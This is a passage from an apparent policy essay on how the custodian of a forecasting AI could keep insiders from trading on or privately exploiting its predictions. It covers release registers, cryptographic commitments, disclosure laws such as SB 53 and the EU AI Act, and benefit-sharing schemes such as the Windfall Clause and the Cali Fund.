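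Kurov and colleagues tested this explanation and found only limited support. A private index built from online prices helped predict surprises in official inflation figures, but inflation was one of the announcements without a drift. Giving more weight to the most accurate economists improved the forecasts for five announcements, only one of which had a drift. They concluded that the cause was still unknown and might be a mixture of leaks and good forecasting. To the extent that forecasting causes the drift, a scientific predictor would make it worse no matter how well the statistics office sealed its room, because the custodian could work out the figure from outside.

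### What changed in Britain in 2017

A policy change in Britain provided a better test because it altered the release procedure while the announcements stayed the same. Ministers, their advisers and other officials used to receive economic statistics 24 hours early to prepare their comments. The number of people with early access to national output figures rose from 10 or 11 in 2006–2009 to around 50 in 2015–2017, and more than 100 could see some of the other data early. The Office for National Statistics ended the practice on July 1, 2017, and the Bank of England did the same three weeks later.

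*Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) examined trading in pound–dollar futures from 2012 to 2019. Before the change, prices drifted ahead of three of the statistics office's four market-moving announcements, those on inflation, industrial production and retail sales. About 42% of the price movement came before the official release, again in the last half hour. After the change, the drift weakened significantly. Prices reacted more strongly at the official time and took longer to settle, as one would expect if fewer people had already traded on the news.

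This is the best available evidence that restricting early access reduces informed trading, but it comes from one country and a handful of announcements, and something else about the currency market could have changed at around the same time. It also doesn't identify anyone who leaked. Officials had the figures for a whole day, yet the drift began only 30 minutes before the release. In their US study, Kurov and colleagues suggested that informed traders wait so that unrelated news can't spoil the bet, or so that their orders are harder to notice when many other people are trading.

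The size of the list matters even if almost everyone on it is honest. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking any given release, and the chances are independent. With *n* people and twelve releases a year, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.999^{12n}$$

This comes to 11% with ten people and 45% with fifty. A custodian that showed its forecasts to 50 officials as a courtesy would take a similar risk, and its forecasts would cover many more subjects. Canada and Germany, which fund LawZero, were among the countries that still gave some officials early access to statistics in 2020, according to a source cited by Kurov and colleagues.

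### Releasing a predictor's answers

The people who write a crop report work in a sealed room to keep them from leaking or trading on the figures before release. The custodian of a predictor could publish its answer before anyone had seen it, because no person has to write it.

Suppose one of the six researchers wants to ask whether the drug trial will fail. On Monday she enters the exact question in a public register, which shows that the predictor will answer it on Friday evening, after the stock market has closed. The system runs the query then and records the answer. The guardrail in Bengio's design checks whether publication would be dangerous. If it finds no danger, the answer and the explanation go straight to a public website, where the researcher reads them at the same time as everyone else. Investors then have the weekend to consider the answer, which reduces the advantage of the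 fastest traders, although prediction markets stay open.

Announcing the question in advance also prevents staff from profiting from the knowledge that a prediction is coming. If only the custodian's staff knew that the predictor was about to be used on this drug, one of them could bet on a sharp price move without knowing the answer, just as she could after an ethics officer refused her request to trade.

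To prevent insiders from trading on an answer, the custodian has to release it almost immediately. An insider can sell 100,000 shares within a day, so cutting the delay from a month to a day might not reduce her profit much. But a one-day lead is nearly useless to a director who wants to build a startup or a minister who wants to abandon a promise gracefully. If the predictor's explanation describes a better molecule, releasing it also works as a defensive publication, so the custodian has to give up most of the patents it might have filed.

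Answers that fail the check need a different treatment. The custodian can seal them with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes what a record contains without revealing it. Suppose the record *m* gives the query's number, the date and the answer 0.84. A computer picks a long random number *r*, joins the two together and puts them through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a string of fixed length:

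$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, *c* has 64 characters. The custodian publishes *c* immediately and keeps *r* and *m* secret. When it reveals them in June, anyone can run the formula and check that the result is *c*. If somebody had changed 0.84 to 0.48, the string would be completely different, and no one knows a practical way to find another record that gives the same string. Without the random number, an outsider who knew the record's wording could guess the percentage by hashing all 101 whole percentages and seeing which one matched.

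A dishonest custodian could still seal two records, one saying 0.84 and the other 0.16, and later open whichever turned out better. It should therefore have to number its commitments and account for every one. It can also link them in a chain, in which each day's public value depends on everything before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, c_n)$$

If the custodian removed an old entry, every later value would change, and anybody who had saved yesterday's value would notice. The chain doesn't stop an insider from trading before a record opens, but it gives investigators reliable evidence of what the predictor answered and when.

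### Questions that never reach the register

The register covers only queries that pass through it. An engineer who can copy the predictor's files to another computer can ask it anything, and even a perfect chain of commitments will not show it. The custodian could keep the files on machines that run only registered queries, and an outside auditor could compare the register with the amount of computing those machines used. If they ran for 10,000 hours in a month and the registered queries account for only 9,000, somebody has to explain the other 1,000. But one question about a drug trial might take a few minutes, which would be easy to hide in the ordinary variation in computing time.

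*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that employees may misuse a model the public doesn't know about, and that safety tests just before release come too late to stop them. It therefore recommends better monitoring of internal use.

The custodian also chooses what to ask the AI. If its largest donor makes the failing drug, the custodian can avoid asking about it, and the register will correctly show that nobody has asked. Outsiders should therefore be able to submit questions. The custodian could pick some of these by lot each week and put them to the AI, which would make it harder to avoid a topic.

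An insider could also split a revealing question into parts. Instead of asking about the trial, she could ask whether the disease has a second biochemical route, and separately whether the drug blocks it. Both answers would be public, but few investors would see what they implied together. Her lead would come from knowing what to look for, which is much closer to the advantage of a good analyst than to trading on a secret, and a determined outsider could find the same connection. That becomes harder as the custodian publishes more, because publishing an important fact among a million answers does little to make it known.

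### Answers that have to stay secret

A rule requiring immediate publication would need at least three exceptions. The table shows one way to handle them, with illustrative dates.

| Reason for holding an answer back | Who may see it | When it becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| It could help someone make a weapon | Outside safety reviewers and the responsible agency | When the reviewers consider it safe, after a fresh review each year |
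| It contains a customer's confidential work | The customer, and an auditor if there is a dispute | When the customer's patent application is published, or after three years |
| It could cause or prevent what it predicts | The body that can act on it | After the event, or on a fixed date |

In all three cases, the custodian would immediately publish a commitment and report how many answers it was holding back and why. The people who knew the answers would face the same trading and investment limits as other insiders. These substitutes are weaker than publication because they again depend on people obeying rules, but they apply to fewer answers and fewer people.

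**Dangerous answers.** METR accepts that openness sometimes reduces security and that companies need not share everything about their models. The custodian can often release part of a dangerous answer. For example, the probability that a drug trial will fail is harmless, even if the explanation describes a biochemical route that a poisoner could use. Publishing only the probability would remove the custodian's advantage in trading the company's shares while keeping the mechanism secret. The main risk is that the custodian will call valuable answers dangerous. Reviewers who own nothing that the answer could affect should therefore make the final decision, and the answer should be published by default unless they renew the restriction.

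**Customers' work.** A drug maker would not use a predictor that published its questions, since even one question can reveal which protein the company is working on. But an exception for customers would let anyone who can pay see predictions before the public does. A hedge fund could ask about the trial as a customer and trade on the answer, much as Thomson Reuters' subscribers traded on data they received two seconds early. One solution is to keep an answer private only if it depends on data the customer supplied. The hedge fund's question uses only the custodian's data, so the answer would go to everyone. A drug maker that uploads its laboratory results would get privacy for a limited time. The custodian would lose some revenue, and an insider could still pose as a customer or ask a friend to become one.

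**Forecasts that change the outcome.** Suppose the country's largest bank has a 30% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and that savers withdraw more money the worse the forecast is. If the custodian publishes a probability *p*, the true chance of failure becomes

$$f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$$

A published forecast *p* is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 0.6. An honest and accurate announcement would double the risk.

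The problem can be worse if savers react suddenly. Suppose they leave their money in the bank when the published chance of failure is below 50%, which keeps the actual chance at 10%, but rush to withdraw it when the forecast is 50% or more, which raises the chance to 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be accurate once published, as rival forecasts of a coup might be, and whoever chose between them would largely decide whether the bank survived. Publishing the forecast would therefore not remove the need to trust the custodian. A sealed forecast for the bank's regulator would be safer, as long as the regulator's staff were subject to something like the crop statute. The custodian should also keep the prime minister from seeing the forecast early if an election is near.

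### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A company can publish an AI's outputs without releasing the AI. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A month earlier, it had claimed to have solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with the same model. According to The Next Web, the manuscripts include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

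Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so readers can verify those results without using the model or trusting OpenAI. The company warned that the other results could contain errors. A forecast of a drug trial has no equivalent of a Lean proof, so readers would have to judge it by the predictor's record.

The publication ended OpenAI's lead on these results, but it was voluntary, and OpenAI decided what to publish and when. Without a register of what the model was asked, outsiders can't tell whether the 722 manuscripts are everything the model found or only what OpenAI was willing to give away. Publishing pure mathematics also gives up little profit, because few theorems move a share price or qualify for a patent. Publishing a forecast that the company could have traded on would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

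### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 places most of its duties on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must send the state their summaries of risks from internal use and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through certain routes such as help with weapons or a model escaping control. Secretly betting on a drug trial falls far short of that definition. The summaries of internal-use risks are also exempt from California's public-records law.

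SB 53 requires a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others. A predictor used only by the custodian's own staff would not require one. The law protects employees only when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53 itself, so a researcher who reported a colleague's trades would have to rely on other whistleblower laws. A nonprofit with LawZero's present funding would probably be below the revenue threshold in any case.

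New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents. It addresses severe physical or economic harm and does not require developers to publish a model's predictions.

The EU AI Act expressly exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their outputs. A custodian that traded on its model's forecasts could hardly claim that research was its only purpose. However, the act's duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the market. Recital 97 suggests that this does not include a model used for purely internal processes, if the processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The act also requires labels on some AI-generated content, but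 this rule does not require anyone to publish the content.

None of the three laws requires a custodian to keep a register of internal queries, identify the people who can make them, or publish any answer by any date. The SEC's Regulation FD comes closer in one respect. It generally requires a listed company that deliberately gives important information to selected investors to release it to the public at the same time. But it covers only information about the company itself. It would apply if the custodian's head told a favoured fund manager that the custodian's own revenue was about to fall, but not if he told her that another company's drug was about to fail.

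AI Frontiers recommends that the US government require companies to reveal more about their most capable internal systems and how they use them. Legislators could start by requiring a predictor's custodian to publish its chain of commitments and the number of people with access every day, and to give an outside body a copy of the full register. This would make secret trading easier to prove without exposing customers' questions or dangerous recipes. But insiders would keep their lead until the law also set a deadline for publishing the answers.

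## Sharing the benefits

Publishing the drug trial forecast removes the profit from it. The custodian may not want to publish the better molecule, because a company has to earn something from a drug to pay for its trials. Benefit-sharing lets the custodian profit but binds it to pass part of the gains to outsiders.

Suppose the molecule brings in royalties of $150 million a year. The custodian could share the money, for example by paying 20%, or $30 million, to public hospitals. It could share the rights by letting any manufacturer make the drug. Or it could share access to the predictor, so chemists elsewhere could look for the next molecule themselves.

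Sharing the profit makes more sense for the molecule, which is a discovery in Hirshleifer's sense, than for the forecast. If the custodian made $400,000 by betting against the drug company and gave half to a hospital, the investors on the other side would still have lost $400,000.

### A promise made before the money arrives

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise now to donate part of any enormous profit they might earn later. They treat an annual profit of about 1% of world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, as a windfall. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. World output will be about $128 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses forecasts from the International Monetary Fund. A company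 with a profit of $2 trillion would owe the following:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $128 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1.152 trillion | 1% | $11.5 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Next $11.52 trillion | 20% | $144 billion |
| Above 10% | Anything over $12.8 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The total is $155.5 billion, a little under 8% of the profit. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was profitable enough to owe anything. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output.

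The company would make the promise in a contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the donations and spends them. The distributor could promise something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's generosity, which would make the contract binding in the ordinary way. US courts also tend to enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return.

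Shareholders might object that the directors were giving away their money. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts judge such a decision by what the directors knew when they made it, and that a small chance of a large donation costs little on average. An earlier version (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running a company that investors valued at $100 million, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

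This argument works only while a windfall looks unlikely. A custodian whose predictor has just found a dozen valuable drugs would have less reason to sign a Windfall Clause, and its directors would find the promise harder to defend in court. No large AI company is known to have signed one.

Governments could tax the profits instead. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way for when taxes fall short. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. But they point out that a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and that donations can go to people in other countries. Tax revenue mostly stays in the country that collects it.

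### How a company might avoid paying

The AI researcher Jan Leike argued in 2020 that a company would have a huge incentive to find a loophole once it owed money. In his example, from *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a company with an annual profit of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid paying for one year. The $10 trillion figure is too high for the illustrative schedule, under which the company would owe about $1.96 trillion at today's world output, but the company could still hire a great many lawyers for much less than it owed.

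One loophole would be to move profits to a subsidiary that had not signed. Companies already do something similar to avoid tax. Chiocchetti and Moreau Kastler (2025) found that when rising commodity prices brought extractive companies an extra dollar of profit, about 20 cents of it ended up in affiliates in tax havens. Between 2016 and 2023 this came to roughly 17% of the industry's windfall profits.

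O'Keefe and colleagues would close this loophole by counting the consolidated profit of the parent company and all its subsidiaries, so moving money within the group would not reduce the total. If a company sold its AI to a firm that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit. Nor could the company lawfully empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because it has to allow for its debts before it pays its shareholders.

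Consolidating the group's profits does not protect the donation if money leaves the group. If the custodian overpays a director's private startup by $50 million for laboratory work, the group's profit falls by $50 million and, in the 20% bracket, its donation falls by $10 million. The director's self-dealing then takes money from the clause's beneficiaries as well as from the custodian.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that the law offers no satisfactory remedy against a company that breaks its promise, even if the breach is clear. Courts normally try to give the injured side what it would have received if the contract had been kept, here the full $155.5 billion. But if a court instead used the promise's value on the day of signing, when the chance of owing that sum was perhaps 1%, the company would pay about $1.6 billion, before interest, and keep the rest.

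A company with that much money might also bribe or threaten the people who enforce the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a good record, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor shares in the company and any AI that could help the company win a lawsuit between them. They don't claim that these measures would be enough.

The clause's largest weakness against self-dealing is its high threshold. A custodian making $400,000 a trade would need 320,000 successful trades in a year before it owed anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause is meant for a small set of extreme futures and that other policies should deal with the rest. A custodian could sign a stricter version that took, say, 20% of all income from the predictor's findings. This would cover the royalties on the molecule, though the distributor would still depend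 on the custodian to report them honestly.

### OpenAI's cap and the founders' pledges

In 2019 OpenAI tried a different way of sharing a windfall. It created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, with lower caps for later investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. If one of the first investors put in $10 million and the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

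OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It said it would start by spending $25 billion on health and protection against AI risks.

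The two arrangements share very different parts of the profit. Let *V* be the total value that the company eventually produces for its owners, and *C* the most that all the capped investors together could have received. If the investors were paid first, the nonprofit would have got *V* − *C* under the caps. It now gets 0.26*V*, ignoring the warrant and any later share sales that shrink its stake. The caps would have given it more whenever

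$$V > \frac{C}{0.74}$$

OpenAI never published a total for *C*. If it were $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received more under the caps than from its shares once the company produced more than $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion from its shares. Under the new arrangement, the nonprofit gets something even if the company is only moderately successful. But it gives up most of the money in the extreme case the caps were meant for, unless the warrant turns out to be very large.

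The caps were a voluntary promise that lasted six years, until the company needed investors who wanted ordinary shares and replaced them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change because a charity was involved, but they accepted it after negotiating conditions. No official would have had that role if an ordinary company had made the same promise to nobody in particular.

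Individual founders have also promised to give away much of their wealth. In 2024, Sam Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a moral but not legally binding commitment to give away most of his. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of theirs. Anthropic's listing has since made it easier for them to turn shares into donations, so outsiders may soon be able to see how much they give. The charity Founders Pledge offers founders a legally binding contract to donate part of what they make from selling a company.

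A pledge does not restrict how the founder gets rich. A founder who made $10 billion with the help of a predictor and gave away 80% would keep $2 billion and choose who received the other $8 billion. Her gifts to universities and political causes can also win her influence, so a pledge only partly prevents her from turning wealth into power.

### A fund for genetic data

The closest thing to a treaty on sharing the benefits of a predictive AI concerns genetic data. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which took effect in 1993, companies that earn money from a country's plants, animals and microbes are supposed to share it with that country. A later agreement, the Nagoya Protocol, requires permission to collect a sample. But once a scientist has sequenced the sample and put the data online, a drug company can download the data without visiting the country the sample came from.

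Countries therefore created the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. It asks large companies in industries that use genetic data, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, to pay 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, without trying to trace each sequence to a product. At least half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

A company with revenue of $10 billion and profit of $2 billion would pay $20 million at 1% of profit, but only $10 million at 0.1% of revenue. The two amounts are equal when profit is 10% of revenue, so more profitable companies, including most large drug companies, would save money by choosing revenue. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target* reports an estimate that the 15 largest drug companies could have paid $756 million for 2025, although 1% of their combined profit of about $161 billion would be $1.61 billion.

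None of them has paid, because payment is voluntary. By November 10, 2026, the fund had received $10,588 from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments*. The goal was about $1 billion a year. The first payment, $1,000, came from TierraViva AI, a British firm.

The drug industry's international federation objects that the fund overlaps with existing laws and that not every medicine depends on digital genetic data. Companies have also asked for certificates confirming that a payment covers all their use of the data, which is hard to guarantee because they can get the same sequence from many places. Countries confirmed the recommended rates at a summit in Armenia in October 2026, as Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17* reports, but left most of the other rules to their next meeting, in 2028.

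The companies can delay paying because they already have the sequence data. The three main databases are free and let users remain anonymous, and they record 34 million downloads a year. Only 16% of the sequences include their country of origin, so even if the fund were full, it would be hard to decide who had earned the money.

A predictor's custodian could make sure its customers paid by refusing to answer until they did. Collecting from the custodian itself would be much harder, because it could never lose access to its own machine, and it would probably profit most. A government or distributor would need another way to make it pay, such as control over its licence to operate or over part of its computing power.

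### The high seas and the next pandemic

The high-seas treaty, which took effect in January 2026, covers life in the parts of the ocean that belong to no country. Its members must require companies and scientists under their jurisdiction to report when they collect marine organisms for their genes, and later to report how they used them. Samples and genetic data must go into public collections, normally within three years of first use. The treaty also provides for payments, which could include a percentage of sales, but its members have not yet chosen a formula. Until they do, richer member governments are to pay into a fund and companies owe nothing.

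Under the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. WHO members adopted the agreement in May 2025, but it is not in force, so no manufacturer has had to supply anything under it yet. Countries can sign it only after they adopt an annex with the rules for this exchange, which they had planned to do in May 2026. Then 60 of them have to ratify it before it takes effect.

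Since 2012, an older WHO scheme for influenza has asked the manufacturers that use its network of flu laboratories for a total of about $28 million a year, and they have paid most of it. They need new virus samples every year to keep their vaccines up to date, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the network. The companies that the Cali Fund asks for money have no such reason to pay.

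These treaties would do little to constrain an American custodian. The United States never joined the biodiversity convention, has left the WHO and has not ratified the high-seas treaty. Other countries could still impose conditions on a custodian that wanted to sell in their markets.

### Permission to use a discovery

A custodian that patents the better molecule can share it through an open licence, which lets anyone use it on published terms. Google DeepMind openly licensed the predictions of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2022 it expanded a free database to more than 200 million predicted structures, which anyone may use for any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as they credit the source. As with defensive publication, an open licence on a drug might leave no company willing to pay for the trials. The custodian could instead license one company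 to sell the drug in rich countries and let anyone make it for poor ones.

If the custodian refuses, a government can issue a compulsory licence, which lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent. International trade rules allow this as long as the owner receives adequate payment, and they usually require the would-be user to try to negotiate first. In 2012 India let a local company, Natco, make Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar. Natco charged about 97% less than Bayer and had to pay Bayer a royalty of 6%, later raised to 7%.

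Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or company that makes an invention with US federal money can usually keep the patent, but the government may use the invention without paying. The government can also "march in" and force the owner to license the invention to others, for example if the owner isn't bringing it to market or cannot meet a health need. The National Institutes of Health has repeatedly refused petitions to use this power to lower drug prices.

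The act would apply to a custodian only if U.S. federal money had funded the work, so it would not cover discoveries LawZero made with Canadian and German grants. It also covers only inventions that are or may be patentable. If the predictor produced a molecule and no human conceived it, a custodian might argue that the molecule was not such an invention and that the government had no rights in it.

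A compulsory licence applies only to an existing patent, so it would not make the custodian reveal a molecule it had kept secret or the list of 990 that will not work. OpenAI's idea of taking a share in its customers' discoveries would move the benefits the other way, from the people who use an AI to the company that controls it.

### Reserved time on the predictor

Outside scientists could make their own discoveries if the custodian reserved part of the predictor's time for them. Similarly, Chile hosts many of the world's best telescopes, and in return astronomers at Chilean institutions generally get 10% of the observing time.

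An independent committee could award time on the predictor to the best proposals, as committees do for telescopes. But outsiders given 10% of the queries would probably make less than 10% of the discoveries. The custodian's staff would know from experience which questions get useful answers. They could also follow up a surprising result the same afternoon, while an outsider might have to wait for the next round of proposals.

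The custodian could also restrict which predictions outsiders can request. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, scientists could use it for free on a website, but only for noncommercial work and, at first, only for ten predictions a day. They could not use it to predict how a protein would bind to most possible drugs. Isomorphic Labs, a drug developer with the same parent company, had helped build the system and was using it to design drugs. About six months later, academic scientists could apply for a copy of the model, still for noncommercial use only.

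This was useful to biologists, and a company that pays for research can reasonably keep some of the commercial value. But the limit on possible drugs applied to exactly the work in which outsiders could have competed with Isomorphic. A custodian that wanted credit for sharing while protecting its own drug team could set a similar limit. The committee that awards the time should therefore also decide which questions are too dangerous to allow.

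### Whether sharing reduces self-dealing

A duty to share can increase the temptation to self-deal. Take the leader who owns a fraction *a* of a startup and *b* of the custodian, and can secretly give the startup a finding worth *D* dollars. Without sharing, this makes her (*a* − *b*)*D* richer. Now suppose the custodian must give away a fraction *s* of what it earns from its findings. Keeping the finding at the custodian earns her less than before, so her gain from diverting it becomes

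$$\bigl(a - b(1-s)\bigr)D$$

Suppose an insider owns 10% of both the custodian, which controls the AI, and a startup. If neither company has to share, she gains nothing by diverting a $50 million finding from the custodian to the startup. If only the custodian has to give away 20%, she gains $1 million, because her stake in the finding is worth $5 million at the startup and $4 million at the custodian. If the startup also had to give away 20%, her gain would be (*a* − *b*)(1 − *s*)*D*, where *a* and *b* are her stakes in the startup and the custodian, *s* is the fraction given away and *D* is the finding's value. Because her stakes are equal, that gain is zero. The duty to share should therefore apply to the finding, whoever ends up with it.

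Sharing can also give somebody a reason to look for self-dealing. Directors who have all profited from a secret arrangement will not sue one another. But if a director takes the molecule to his own company, a hospital fund owed 20% of the royalties on it loses $30 million a year. If the fund's contract lets it inspect the custodian's accounts and query logs, it might find out and sue.

But the fund would also depend on the custodian's success. If the custodian earned its money by trading on forecasts, a hospital that received part of the profit might prefer not to ask who had lost money on those trades. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the risk of moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly elsewhere. They answer that the clause is still worth having and that governments and the public should keep pressing the companies. That is reasonable if the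 donations are large, but hospitals and charities that need the money may be reluctant to do so.

The leaders might also gain personally. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of signing companies and leave them with more wealth and power than ordinary corporate governance would. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some influence over how the money is spent, to encourage them to sign. A chief executive who could direct even a tenth of the $155.5 billion would have more to give away each year than almost any foundation. The distributor should therefore choose the recipients without the company's advice.

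None of these schemes would take anything from an employee who looks up the drug trial, bets against the company through her brother's account and makes $400,000:

| Scheme | What it shares | Why it misses her trade |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A company's reported profit above $128 billion | The profit is her brother's, on paper |
| Profit cap | Investors' returns above a limit | She profits from another company's shares |
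| Founders' pledge | The wealth of those who sign | She has signed nothing |
| Cali Fund | The profit or revenue of companies that use genetic data | Her profit is not in any company's accounts |
| High-seas treaty | Marine samples, data and perhaps sales | She has collected and sold nothing |
| Pandemic agreement | Virus samples, vaccines, treatments and tests | She makes no medicine |
| Open or compulsory licence | The right to use an invention | Her forecast is not an invention |
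| Reserved query time | Use of the predictor | She can still ask her own questions |

A founder who made the same trade could leave the profit out of the wealth she had pledged to give away. Reserving time for outside scientists could even make secret trading more common, because a scientist who asked about the drug trial would learn the answer before investors did. The custodian would have to hold these scientists to the same trading limits as its own staff, or publish the answers as soon as the scientists received them.
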